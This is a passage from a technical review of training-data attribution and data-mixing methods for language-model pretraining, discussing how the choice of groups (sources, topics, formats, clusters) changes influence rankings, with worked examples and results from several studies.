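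Clustering can also exaggerate the differences between groups. Suppose four documents have scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2 purely because of noise. Clustering by gradient would probably group the two negative scores together and the two positive ones together, giving averages of −1.5 and 1.5. Source labels that happened to pair −2 with 2 and −1 with 1 would give averages of 0. The gradient clusters would look far more informative.

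Circularity does less harm in data mixing because the finished model is still tested on separate benchmarks. In attribution, a researcher can form the groups with one checkpoint and score them with another, or with a separately trained model, so the same noise does not affect both steps. Retraining without the cluster is a stricter test, but it requires a fixed list of the cluster's documents.

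## How group boundaries, sizes and numbers change the ranking

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, and a researcher has scored each one's influence on a model's science test results. A positive score means the document helped. Each document comes from either a web crawl or an encyclopedia and is about either science or entertainment, which gives four cells.

| Cell | Documents | Mean score | Summed score |
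|---|---|---|---|
| Web, science | 100 | +3 | +300 |
| Web, entertainment | 800 | −0.1 | −80 |
| Encyclopedia, science | 50 | +3 | +150 |
| Encyclopedia, entertainment | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If the researcher groups the documents by source and adds up the scores, the web ranks first with 300 − 80 = 220, and the encyclopedia gets 150 + 0 = 150. But the web has 900 documents and the encyclopedia only 100, so the encyclopedia ranks first by mean score, with 1.5 against the web's 0.24. If the researcher groups by topic instead, science gets 300 + 150 = 450 and entertainment gets −80. Science then has all of the positive score, and the ranking no longer compares the web with the encyclopedia.

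All three results correctly summarise the same 1,000 numbers. A developer who is thinking of dropping the crawl would want the sum, and one who has room for a hundred more pages would want the mean. Neither source ranking shows why the encyclopedia has the higher mean. A science page scores 3 in both sources, but the encyclopedia is ahead because half of its pages are about science, compared with one in nine web pages. Someone who saw only the source ranking could easily conclude that encyclopedic writing teaches science better, which the table doesn't support.

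### Small changes that reverse the order

Web crawls often contain copies of encyclopedia pages. If 12 of the 100 web science pages are such copies and a more careful corpus builder labels them "encyclopedia", the web's sum falls from 220 to 184 and the encyclopedia's rises from 150 to 186. Relabelling 1.2% of the corpus reverses the order by sum but not the order by mean.

The sum also depends on how finely the researcher divides each source. If the 900 web pages came from ten monthly crawls with the same mix of pages, and each crawl counted as a group, every crawl would score 22 and the encyclopedia would lead with 150, even though the text had not changed. Sums therefore favour sources that the researcher leaves undivided, which in practice often means the web crawl.

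Means also depend on whether we count documents or tokens, because documents vary in length. Developers budget in tokens. If encyclopedia pages averaged 4,000 tokens and web pages 500, the encyclopedia would score 0.375 per thousand tokens and the web 0.49, so the web would come first again.

### How much of the variation a partition explains

One way to compare partitions without choosing between sums and means is to ask how much of the variation in document scores each one explains. Let $s_i$ be the score of document $i$, $\bar s$ the mean over all $N$ documents, and $\bar s_k$ the mean in group $k$, which has $n_k$ documents. The variance then splits exactly into two parts:

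$$\frac1N\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)^2=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar s_k-\bar s)^2}_{\text{between groups}}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}(s_i-\bar s_k)^2}_{\text{within groups}}$$

The first part measures how far the group means lie from the overall mean, and the second measures how far documents lie from their group's mean. A partition explains the scores well if the first part makes up most of the total.

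In the invented corpus the scores add up to 370, so the overall mean is 0.37. Assume for now that all documents in a cell have the same score. The total variance is then

$$0.1(2.63)^2+0.8(0.47)^2+0.05(2.63)^2+0.05(0.37)^2\approx1.221$$

Grouping by topic gives a science group of 150 documents with a mean of 3 and an entertainment group of 850 with a mean of −0.094. The variance between these groups is 0.15(2.63)² + 0.85(0.464)² ≈ 1.2206, or 99.96% of the total variance between the four cells. Grouping by source gives a between-group variance of 0.9(0.126)² + 0.1(1.13)² ≈ 0.142, or about 12% of the total.

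Real documents in the same cell would not have identical scores. If the scores in each cell had a standard deviation of 2, the total variance would rise from 1.22 to 5.22, and the shares would fall to 23% for topic and 2.7% for source. Topic would still be a much better partition than source, but most of the variation would lie within the groups. A low share can therefore mean either that the researcher chose the wrong groups or that no simple grouping would do much better.

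### Why more groups always look better

Splitting a group never lowers the share of variance that lies between groups. If a group splits into parts $a$ and $b$, the variance between groups grows by

$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{n_a n_b}{n_a+n_b}\,(\bar s_a-\bar s_b)^2$$

which is zero if the two parts have the same mean and positive otherwise. Splitting the web into science and entertainment adds 0.854 to the 0.142 that source explains, and brings the share from 12% to 82%. Splitting the encyclopedia as well adds 0.225 and brings it to 100%.

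These splits are useful, but the formula also gives useless ones a positive share, because the means of two random halves almost never agree exactly. Sorting $N$ documents into $K$ groups at random explains a share of $(K-1)/(N-1)$ on average. For 1,000 documents and 100 random groups, that is 9.9%, nearly as much as the two source labels explain in the noise-free case. A partition with one document per group explains everything, even though it doesn't summarise the documents at all.

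This matters less for a corpus with millions of scored documents, but influence studies may score only a sample. With 10,000 scored documents, 24 random groups would explain 0.2% of the variance and 576 random groups 5.8%. A fairer comparison calculates the group means from half the documents and tests how well they predict scores in the other half. Chance differences between groups in the first half will not improve predictions in the second.

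Small groups also have less reliable means. The standard error of a group's mean is the standard deviation of its documents' scores divided by the square root of their number. With a standard deviation of 2, the mean of the 50 encyclopedia science pages has a standard error of 0.28. If a researcher divides them into ten disciplines of five pages each, each discipline's mean has a standard error of 0.89. If all ten disciplines are equally useful, with a true mean of 3, the highest measured mean will typically be around 4.4 and the lowest around 1.6, so a ranking might well show mechanics as almost three times as valuable as botany. This problem affects both ranking methods, because small groups whose scores happen to be extreme tend to fill the top and bottom of a long list.

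Totals for large groups can be misleading too. The total of −80 for the web's entertainment pages is weak evidence of harm. With a standard deviation of 2 per document, the standard error of a sum over 800 documents is about 57, so the true total could easily be zero.

### Choosing the number of groups

Researchers rarely choose the number of groups by looking at influence. For the first rounds of their DataWeave pipeline, Peng and colleagues used the silhouette coefficient, which measures separation only in the embedding space. If the embedding model placed the encyclopedia far from the web and science close to entertainment, the coefficient would be highest for two source clusters in the invented corpus, and those would explain 12% of the variance. Ge and colleagues did check the coefficient against the loss of trained models.

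Agreement with written categories is another possible criterion, but NMI is hard to compare across different numbers of clusters. NMI divides mutual information by the average entropy of the two partitions, so a partition with higher entropy must contain more information about topics to keep the same NMI. When Wettig and colleagues went from 24 clusters to 576, which have about twice the entropy, the clusters' NMI with topics and with formats changed by at most 0.03. That small change does not show that the extra clusters added no information.

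If clusters are roughly equal in size, knowing which of 24 clusters a page belongs to narrows it down to the equivalent of about five equally likely topics and ten formats. With 576 clusters, that falls to between two and three topics and about eight formats. Finer clusters therefore separate topics much better but formats only slightly better, so a physics tutorial and a physics paper will still often end up in the same cluster.

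### From 1,000 clusters to 21 groups

The most detailed experiment on the number of clusters is in *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a data-mixing method from NVIDIA, also known as Nemotron-CLIMB. The researchers took about 500 billion tokens from the best-rated part of a cleaned web corpus, embedded the documents with stella_en_400M_v5 and grouped them into 1,000 clusters with k-means.

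They then discarded low-quality clusters. A large language model rated a million texts from 1 to 5 on overall quality, educational value, informational value and advertising, and the researchers trained small classifiers to predict its ratings. Only 240 clusters passed a threshold of 3. The researchers merged clusters whose centres were close together, which left 16, and added five existing collections: Cosmopedia, FineWeb-Edu, Python-Edu and two sets of academic text. The final partition therefore combines clusters with source labels and contains about 800 billion tokens.

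The other 760 clusters never entered the search because of their quality ratings, so their absence from the final mixture isn't evidence of how they would have affected a model. The ratings are a language model's assessment of the text, so they might have excluded a cluster of rude but informative forum threads.

To find good proportions, Diao and colleagues trained a proxy model with 350 million parameters on each of 64 random mixtures of the 21 groups. They fitted regression trees to predict a mixture's score from its proportions and drew 32 more mixtures from those with the best predictions. They repeated this with another 16, for 112 runs in all. They then took a model with a billion parameters that had already trained on 10 trillion tokens and trained it on 40 billion tokens of the best mixture. The experiment therefore measures what each group adds to an extensively trained model.

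The table gives the larger model's average score on six reasoning benchmarks for different numbers of initial clusters and final groups.

| Initial clusters | Final groups | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 21 | 59.90 |
| 64 | 21 | 60.12 |
| 100 | 21 | 60.44 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 60.41 |
| 2,000 | 21 | 60.24 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 60.59 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 60.25 |

For comparison, equal weights for all groups scored 57.93, and the earlier RegMix method scored 59.37. Diao and colleagues conclude that their method is not particularly sensitive to the number of clusters, which seems right for finding a good mixture. All seven versions beat RegMix, and the best and worst are 0.69 points apart. Doubling the number of proxy runs to 224 raised the score by about as much, from 60.41 to 61.12. The table has no repeated runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

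The result is much less reassuring for attribution, because two partitions can lead to equally good models while giving weight to different text. This difference cannot be detected from a benchmark average. Comparing the total weight each document received under each partition would test for it. Changing the embedding model would be another natural test, but the experiments used the same one throughout.

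### What a group's weight means

Diao and colleagues checked whether the weights depended on the size of the proxy. With proxies of 62 million and 350 million parameters, most of the weight for general reasoning went to the same four groups, though in different proportions. Two of these groups were clusters about the natural sciences, and the other two were Cosmopedia and FineWeb-Edu. This is decent evidence that the leading groups do not depend on one particular proxy.

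Most of the other groups had weights near zero, but this doesn't show that they lacked influence. When the researchers sampled the candidate mixtures, they deliberately favoured sparse ones, which give most groups little or no weight. Overlap between groups also affects the weights. The researchers suggest that when two clusters are very similar, including one of them may be enough. So if someone splits a useful group into two similar halves, the search may give all the weight to one half and none to the other, and a ranking by weight would put them at opposite ends.

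Clusters more similar to the test also do not necessarily receive more weight. For the science and engineering questions of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the cluster whose average embedding was closest to the questions covered physics and materials and received 36% of the weight. A less similar cluster, covering biology, genetics, astronomy and climate, received 61%.

A group's place in the ranking can also depend on what the model learned before the experiment began. When Diao and colleagues later searched for a mixture to train a model from scratch, they found much more even weights. They explain that a model with a strong foundation can concentrate on a few areas, whereas a new one needs variety.

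The equal-weights baseline also depends on how the corpus is divided, because it gives every cluster the same share of training tokens. In the invented corpus, 15% of the documents are about science. If all documents have the same length, giving equal weight to the two sources raises science's share to 31%, and giving equal weight to the two topics raises it to 50%. A claim that a method does better than equal weights therefore means something different in each case.

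### How many proxy runs more groups need

A rough calculation shows why Wettig and colleagues did not search directly over all 576 combinations of their topics and formats. Suppose a researcher draws $n$ mixtures evenly from all possible mixtures of $K$ groups, trains a proxy on each and fits a linear regression. If the scores scatter around the fitted line with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the difference between two groups' coefficients is

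$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2K(K+1)}{n}}$$

The error grows with $K$ because each group's share of a mixture gets smaller and varies less between mixtures, so a regression can hardly detect the group's effect. With 24 groups, a typical group has about 4% of the tokens, and its share varies by about 4 percentage points from one mixture to another. With 576 groups, both figures are below 0.2.

For the same precision, $n$ has to grow in proportion to $K(K+1)$, so going from 24 groups to 576 multiplies the number of runs by about 554. For each partition they tested, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 proxies with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens each. By the rule of thumb in the survey by Xu and colleagues, that training takes six operations per parameter per token, these runs took nearly 90% as much computation as their final model, which had a billion parameters and trained on 29 billion tokens.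 Running 554 times as many proxies would take as much computation as training about 490 final models.

Mixtures that concentrate on a few groups vary each group's share more, so the required number of runs grows only in proportion to $K$. The search would then take as much computation as training about 21 final models. But small groups have too little text for such mixtures. If a corpus of 200 billion tokens is split into 576 groups, the average group has 350 million tokens, which would fill about a third of one proxy run. Wettig and colleagues faced a milder form of this limit when they chose their final mixtures, and they capped each group at 6.5 times its natural share to avoid using up its documents.

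All this assumes that each group's effect is independent of the others. Xu and colleagues' method, MoDoMoDo, drops this assumption by adding a term for every pair of groups. Because the proportions add up to one, the formula for $K$ groups has $K(K+1)/2$ independent coefficients, or 231 for 21 groups and 166,176 for 576. CLIMB's 112 runs are too few to determine even 231 coefficients. Regression trees avoid this problem by ignoring most possible interactions, but they cannot recover information that the runs do not contain.

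Influence scores avoid this cost, provided that each group has enough scored documents for a reliable mean.

Wettig and colleagues warn that even with 24 groups, their predicted proportions are sensitive to noise, because they are based on relatively few runs with small models, and may not carry over to larger models.

### What groups miss in a quality filter

Any partition treats the documents in a group as interchangeable. To measure what this loses, Wettig and colleagues studied quality filters, which score each document separately. The filter behind the FineWeb-Edu dataset is a small model that imitates a larger model's ratings of educational value. DCLM-fasttext uses word pairs to recognise text resembling a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Each filter selected its highest-scoring documents, totalling 29 billion tokens, from the same corpus of 200 billion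 tokens.

A filter of this kind also changes the proportions of topics and formats. DCLM-fasttext and FineWeb-Edu's filter both increased the shares of science, health, history and politics, and of academic writing and tutorials. DCLM-fasttext kept far more text about entertainment and games than FineWeb-Edu's filter did, and more comment sections and creative writing.

To separate the two effects, Wettig and colleagues calculated the proportions of topics and formats in each filtered corpus, then built new corpora with the same proportions by picking documents at random within each group. The new corpora keep a filter's mixture but not its choice of individual pages. The table gives the average score on nine benchmarks for models with a billion parameters.

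| Training text | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Filter's topic proportions only | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Filter's format proportions only | 52.5 | 52.0 |
| Filter's topic and format proportions | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| The filter itself | 54.2 | 55.1 |

Copying both topic and format proportions recovered 84% of the average gain from FineWeb-Edu, but only 35% of the gain from DCLM-fasttext. Most of the gain from FineWeb-Edu's educational-quality filter therefore came from including more of certain kinds of page, while DCLM-fasttext mostly selected better pages within each kind. Wettig and colleagues note that scores for individual documents might capture misspellings and factual errors, which their categories do not.

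The analysis resembles the variance split, where the mixture's gain is the part between groups and the rest is the part within them. The part between groups again grew as the partition became finer. For FineWeb-Edu, topics alone recovered 0.8 points, formats alone 0.9, and the two together 2.2. The combined gain is half a point more than the sum of the separate gains, so the useful pages may lie in particular combinations of topic and format, but a difference that small could also be noise.

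The split between the effect of the mixture and the effect of choosing pages within groups also depends on the mixture. Wettig and colleagues also tested a mixture of topics and formats that they had optimised for two benchmarks. Random pages in those proportions gave an average of 54.6. Applying each filter separately within the groups, in the same proportions, gave 56.2 with FineWeb-Edu and 56.1 with DCLM-fasttext. Choosing pages within groups therefore added 1.6 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 and 2.3 in the filters' own mixtures. So the description of FineWeb-Edu as mostly a change of topics and formats applies to the mixture its filter produces, and is not a fixed property of the filter.

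Benchmark scores also miss some of what changed. Perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better, was 12.1 without a filter, 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu's filter and 12.9 with the copy of its proportions. The copy recovered most of the benchmark gain with less than a third of the rise in perplexity, so the models trained on each corpus learned rather different things. An attribution based on the benchmark average alone would treat the two corpora as almost equivalent.

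Influence scores have an equivalent problem when a group's mean combines two kinds of page. If half of the web science pages in the invented corpus were clear explanations with a score of 6 and the other half were garbled copies with a score of 0, the mean would still be 3. No ranking by source, topic or both would show that all of the group's benefit came from 50 pages.

### When documents overlap

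So far, a group's score has been the sum of its documents' scores. This would be accurate if each document's effect didn't depend on which others were present, but documents repeat one another. In an example from Heo and colleagues, two near-duplicates may each look important, although having both is hardly better than having one. Summing their scores gives both full credit.

Their correction adds the curvature of the target $f$, which the standard influence calculation treats as a straight line. For a group $S$ in a corpus of $N$ documents, their estimate of the effect of removal is

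$$\hat I(S)=\frac1N\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}u_S+\frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S,\qquad u_S=\sum_{z\in S}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$$

Here $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the target, and $u_S/N$ is the estimated parameter shift when the group is removed. The first term is the ordinary sum of influence scores. The second can be written as a sum over all pairs of documents in the group, with $\kappa(a,b)=u_a^{\top}H_f\,u_b$ for each pair. $\kappa$ is usually positive if removing one document would push the model in a similar direction to removing the other, and close to zero if the two documents have unrelated effects.

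The second term matters more in large groups because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents. Suppose each document has an influence score of 0.001, and $\kappa/N^2$ is 0.00001 for every pair, counting each document with itself. For ten documents, the scores sum to 0.01 and the second term adds 0.0005, or 5%. For 1,000 such documents, the scores sum to 1 and the second term adds 5. Pretraining groups may contain millions of documents, and researchers choose them because their members are alike.

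Overlap also makes the total effect depend on where the boundaries lie. In the invented corpus, let $\kappa/N^2$ be 0.02 for any two science documents and zero for all other pairs. The estimated effect of removing the web science pages rises from 300 to 400, and the estimate for the encyclopedia's science pages rises from 150 to 175. Removing all science pages together has an effect of 675, which exceeds the sum of the two separate effects by 100. This difference comes from pairs with one page on each side of the boundary. When only one source is removed, the other still covers much of the same science.

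With ordinary influence scores, the groups in any partition add up to the same total, which is 370 here. With the correction, the source groups add up to 320 + 175 = 495 and the topic groups to 675 − 80 = 595, so the total changes with the partition, as well as the shares. Splitting similar text between two groups makes the two parts look less important than they are together.

Heo and colleagues worked out when two examples overlap for a classifier with two classes. If the examples have similar inputs and the same correct label, $\kappa$ is positive, and adding the second one brings less benefit than its own score suggests. If the inputs are similar but the labels differ, $\kappa$ is negative, and the examples help more together than separately, because together they locate the border between the classes. The same reasoning applies to classifiers with many classes. A language model classifies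 in this way when it predicts the next token, so two passages that begin alike and continue differently may well complement each other.

Tests compared the estimate with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, using images and tabular data. Each group consisted of one example and its nearest neighbours, usually 400 examples in total. The corrected estimate ranked the groups more accurately than the plain sum in all six cases, improving the rank correlation with the true effects by up to 0.67. An older correction, which adds curvature to the path of the parameters instead of to the target, was unstable. Adding up the scores from two other attribution methods, TRAK and TracIn, worked about as well as the plain sum.

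They also used the correction to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B. For each target task, they selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instructions and fine-tuned the model on that subset. The procedure adds one example at a time and lowers the score of candidates that overlap with those already chosen.

| Task | Random selection | Highest influence scores | With overlap correction |
|---|---|---|---|
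| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.8 | 19.4 | 52.7 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 24.7 | 20.6 | 30.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 90.0 | 88.7 | 90.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 56.5 | 48.7 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.5 | 77.4 | 79.4 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 69.9 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| Average | 63.0 | 57.3 | 66.9 |

Picking the examples with the highest individual scores did worse than picking at random on six of the seven tasks, and much worse on school mathematics. In a smaller experiment with images of digits, small selections made this way included only a few of the ten digits. This suggests that the method fails because the highest scores tend to go to similar examples. With the overlap correction, the selected examples beat random selection on every task. The correction added almost no computation, since both methods needed about 31 GPU-hours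 for the language model.

The evidence does not come from pretraining, where the corrected formula may be less accurate. The formula is a good approximation only if removing the group causes a small shift in the parameters, because its error grows with the cube of the shift. Removing 400 images may meet this condition, but removing every science page from a web corpus probably would not.

Retraining can directly measure the overlap between two large groups. This takes four models, with one trained on everything, one without the first group, one without the second, and one without either. The overlap is the effect of removing both groups minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Covering every pair of Longpre and colleagues' nine groups from the Pile would take 36 models on top of the ten they trained, plus repeated runs to separate the overlaps from chance differences between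 models.

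## Which groups appear to drive benchmark performance

Most of the evidence about groups and benchmarks comes from training models on different mixtures, so several groups change at once. Wettig and colleagues varied only the kind of group, keeping the corpus, the number of groups and the search method fixed. They divided their 200 billion tokens in three ways, into 24 topics, 24 formats or 24 embedding clusters, then searched for a good mixture of each kind of group and trained a new model on each result.

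### One corpus divided three ways

The search used 512 small proxy models per partition. Wettig and colleagues adapted RegMix, which originally judged its proxies by their loss on C4. They instead used two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, the second of which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Each proxy received five solved examples and a new question, and its score was its loss on the correct answer, divided by the answer's length. Models this small will get many questions wrong, but their losses can still show which mixtures bring them closer to the right answer.

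They fitted regression trees to these losses and looked for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss averaged over both benchmarks. They then drew 29 billion tokens in those proportions and trained a one-billion-parameter model. The last column of the table gives results for the mixture that multiplies the topic weights by the format weights. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Original proportions | Clusters | Topics | Formats | Topics × formats |
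|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 30.3 | 31.8 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 32.7 |
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| PIQA | 71.3 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 74.1 | 73.4 |
| WinoGrande | 56.1 | 58.2 | 54.8 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 59.0 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 60.1 | 62.3 |
| Social IQa | 49.9 | 50.7 | 47.8 | 47.4 | 49.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 62.2 | 66.1 | 70.3 | 65.8 | 69.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 34.0 | 35.2 | 40.6 | 35.9 | 38.8 |
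| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 44.8 | 49.0 | 47.6 | 49.0 |
| Average | 51.6 | 53.2 | 53.7 | 53.4 | 54.6 |

All three partitions improved the average score, with topics slightly ahead. That lead comes entirely from the last three tests, which ask school science questions. The topic mixture raised those scores by 8.1, 6.6 and 5.0 points. On the other six tests it averaged 53.9, compared with 54.0 for the original proportions, 55.2 for formats and 55.4 for clusters. Leaving out the school science tests would therefore reverse the ranking of the three partitions. The table gives only one score per mixture, so the half-point spread in the overall averages could be chance.

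HellaSwag was one of the two benchmarks that guided the search, yet the topic mixture lowered its score from 57.5 to 56.2, while the format mixture raised it to 60.9. The topic mixture gained 1.1 points on MMLU, the other guiding benchmark, so across the two it did no better than the original corpus.

One likely reason is that different kinds of text help on the two benchmarks. The predicted mixture for MMLU greatly increased science and technology, followed by history and health, and among formats it favoured academic writing and question-and-answer forums. The mixture for HellaSwag favoured home and hobbies, fashion and beauty, and above all tutorials. Because the amount of training data is fixed, adding science leaves less room for pages about homes and hobbies. The format mixture improved performance on both benchmarks. When Wettig and colleagues searched for the best mixture for HellaSwag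 alone, clusters did better than either taxonomy.

The small proxies may also be part of the problem. *Decouple Searching from Training* describes tiny-scale proxy experiments as "unreliable". Its method instead trains component models on the candidate datasets at a larger scale and merges them to predict good mixture proportions.

The large-model runs tested only whole mixtures, so they don't show which kinds of text each ability depends on. No run raised the share of science text while holding the relative shares of everything else constant. The claim that science text helps with MMLU therefore rests on the regression over small proxies. The physics tutorial from earlier would be credited with helping on MMLU because it is a science page and on HellaSwag because it is a tutorial, although it is a single page with a single effect on each benchmark.

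How much of a quality filter's benefit a partition can explain also depends on the test. Wettig and colleagues copied the topic proportions that FineWeb-Edu's filter produces. This recovered 55% of the filter's gain on MMLU but only 29% of its gain on the nine-test average. Copying the format proportions recovered 63% and 33%. On HellaSwag, the filter lowered the score from 57.5 to 56.0, but applying it separately within each group of the topic-and-format mixture raised the score to 62.5.

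### Topics against sources

Peng and colleagues ran the most direct test of learned groups against source labels, comparing their 12 topics with SlimPajama's seven sources. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each. The figures here come from the first version of the paper.

The table includes two existing weighting methods, RegMix and temperature sampling, each applied to both kinds of group. Temperature sampling calculates weights from the groups' token counts to even out their shares. The other three mixtures were made by raising or lowering the shares of chosen topics by hand.

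| Mixture | Science questions | Commonsense | Reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 54.52 | 44.42 | 25.07 | 43.49 |
| RegMix, sources | 53.77 | 45.74 | 25.38 | 43.89 |
| RegMix, topics | 54.39 | 45.96 | 26.16 | 44.39 |
| Temperature, sources | 53.64 | 45.47 | 25.76 | 43.81 |
| Temperature, topics | 55.62 | 44.96 | 27.66 | 44.67 |
| Less entertainment | 55.38 | 45.68 | 26.16 | 44.58 |
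| More science | 58.05 | 44.42 | 26.84 | 45.06 |
| More science, relationships and health | 56.36 | 46.23 | 26.52 | 45.23 |

The paper calls the first category "General Knowledge", but it consists of ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ, which all ask science questions.

Weighting by topic beat weighting by source by 0.50 points with RegMix and by 0.86 with temperature sampling. Peng and colleagues' explanation is that a source such as C4 contains both science and entertainment, so increasing its share adds more of both, whereas weighting topics lets a developer increase one and reduce the other. This is reasonable, but the experiment also changed the number of groups from seven to twelve.

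Having more groups gives the developer a wider range of mixtures to choose from, but only if the groups differ in composition. If someone split SlimPajama into twelve groups at random, every group would have the same composition, and every mixture would be practically the same corpus. Twelve topics might beat seven sources because there are more of them, even if topic were no better a basis for grouping than source. More groups can also do harm, because they make the regression over proxies noisier.

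A fairer test would equalize the number of groups, either by merging the topics into seven or by splitting the two crawls by website until there were twelve sources. Peng and colleagues report neither test. In Diao and colleagues' experiments with NVIDIA's mixing method, varying the final number of groups between 15 and 30 barely affected the result, which weakly suggests that the number of groups matters less than the kind. Wettig and colleagues kept the number of groups constant at 24 but did not divide their data by source, since their whole corpus came from Common Crawl.

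The two best averages also come from topic mixtures that had no comparable source mixture. For example, no run gave arXiv or StackExchange the extra share that science received. With the same topics, switching from RegMix's weights to the best hand-picked weights raised the average by 0.84 points, about as much as switching from sources to topics did. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the units from the effect of how they were weighted.

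Another problem with the hand-picked topics is that Peng and colleagues had already raised each topic in turn in an earlier experiment, and science, relationships and health gave the largest gains on the same nine tests. Good results from raising those topics in the second experiment are therefore only partly independent evidence.

That earlier experiment is closer to attribution than the mixtures are because it varied one topic at a time. Each model trained on 30 billion uniformly sampled tokens, then on 30 billion more in which one topic had roughly 30 percentage points of extra weight. The table gives the change for seven of the twelve topics, relative to a model whose second 30 billion tokens were also sampled uniformly.

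| Topic raised | Science questions | Commonsense | Reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | +3.86 | −0.46 | +1.49 | +1.42 |
| Relationships | +0.76 | +1.15 | +0.50 | +0.88 |
| Health | +0.73 | +0.97 | +0.51 | +0.79 |
| Education | +1.39 | −0.23 | +0.85 | +0.55 |
| Lifestyle | +1.03 | +0.12 | −0.13 | +0.37 |
| Law | +0.01 | −0.26 | +1.39 | +0.20 |
| Entertainment | −0.21 | −0.04 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

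Science text helps most with science questions and slightly hurts commonsense reasoning. But a topic's resemblance to a test was a poor guide to its effect on the score. When Peng and colleagues ran their topic classifier on the benchmark questions, lifestyle was the most common topic in the commonsense tests. Yet extra lifestyle text raised the commonsense score by only 0.12, while text about relationships raised it by 1.15.

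The topics also started at very different sizes, with science making up under 6% of the corpus and entertainment almost 24%. Adding similar weight to each therefore multiplied science text about fivefold and entertainment text less than twofold. Entertainment's small loss doesn't show that a model could do without it, because the model had already trained on plenty of it.

### When in training a group matters

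A mixture usually gives each group one weight for the whole run, although the same text may matter more at one stage than another. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* examined this with 18 runs of the Pythia models and PolyPythia, a set of reruns with different random seeds. Instead of a benchmark, it used the finished model as its reference. If $\theta_t$ are the parameters before an update $\Delta_t$, and $\theta^*$ are the parameters at the end of training, the update's contribution is the reduction in squared distance to the end point:

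$$\lVert\theta^*-\theta_t\rVert^2-\lVert\theta^*-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2=2\Delta_t^{\top}(\theta^*-\theta_t)-\lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, currently at (0, 0), that will finish training at (3, 4). An update of (0.6, 0.8) reduces the squared distance to the final values from 25 to 16, so it contributes 9. An update of (1, −1) from the same starting point increases the squared distance from 25 to 29, so it contributes −4. The researchers split each update among the training examples that produced it.

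They grouped the examples with an NVIDIA classifier that has 26 subject categories. For each stretch of training, they drew 100 examples from every category, so that common subjects would not dominate, and counted how many from each category fell in the top and bottom 5% of contributions. In the first half of training, science and computing text made up much of the bottom 5%. Later it became more common at the top, while books and literature became more common at the bottom. The pattern was broadly the same for models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, though some changes came later in smaller models.

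The evidence is weaker for the early part of this pattern than for the late part. The calculation uses saved checkpoints and ignores how the parameters change between them. To test this shortcut, the researchers retrained parts of the smallest model and saved every step. The rank correlation between estimated and exact contributions was 0.59 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 near the end. The crossover from literature to science also did not appear consistently when the study used loss on held-out text from particular subjects as the end point.

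More importantly for benchmarks, an example can move the parameters towards their final values without improving the model's performance on any test. The final parameters also depend partly on the corpus, so different text might count as helpful if the model were trained on a different mixture.

Studies with a specific target give partly similar results. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* reports results from two of them. The first, *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal, Song and colleagues, 2025), credits each example with its average marginal effect across possible training sets. It found that two sources, arXiv and GitHub, had disproportionately high value for a mathematical target, while a third, general web text, contributed more early in training than later. The second, a study of copyrighted Norwegian text (de la Rosa, Mikhailov,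 Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found that different types of literary text affected downstream tasks differently, which a single score for "literature" would hide.

In *TiKMiX*, Wang, Binbinliu and colleagues report what looks like the opposite of a crossover. Their mixing method relies on "influence ranking invariance", meaning that the relative importance of groups stays largely stable during training. The two findings may be compatible, since the top and bottom 5% of examples can change while the order of the group averages stays the same. The studies may also use different targets and groups, so they do not directly contradict each other.

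### Which sentences teach grammar

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* tested different kinds of group by removing each one from the training data and retraining. Its corpus was 2.4 million sentences of English Wikipedia, so grouping by source would trace every ability to Wikipedia. The study covered 15 grammatical phenomena and used BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "The pilots blamed themselves" and "The pilots blamed herself".

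For each phenomenon, the researchers compared groups of 60,000 sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus:

- Direct evidence, which meant sentences matching hand-written rules for the phenomenon.
- Indirect evidence, which meant the sentences with the highest influence scores among those that did not match the rules.
- Sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test pairs, according to BM25, a word-matching score common in search engines.
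- Random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies to the indirect evidence.

The validation involved removing one group at a time and training a new 67-million-parameter model, using five different initialisations. It required 270 models in total.

Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences for all 15 phenomena and all five initialisations. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing indirect evidence also lowered accuracy more than removing sentences with similar vocabulary and, more surprisingly, more than removing direct evidence. The researchers could make the last comparison only for the five phenomena with at least 60,000 sentences of direct evidence.

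Redundancy probably explains much of that last result. For those five phenomena, the researchers removed only a random sample of the direct evidence, so the model could still learn from the rest. Either the sentences with high influence scores were harder to replace, or the researchers removed more of them.

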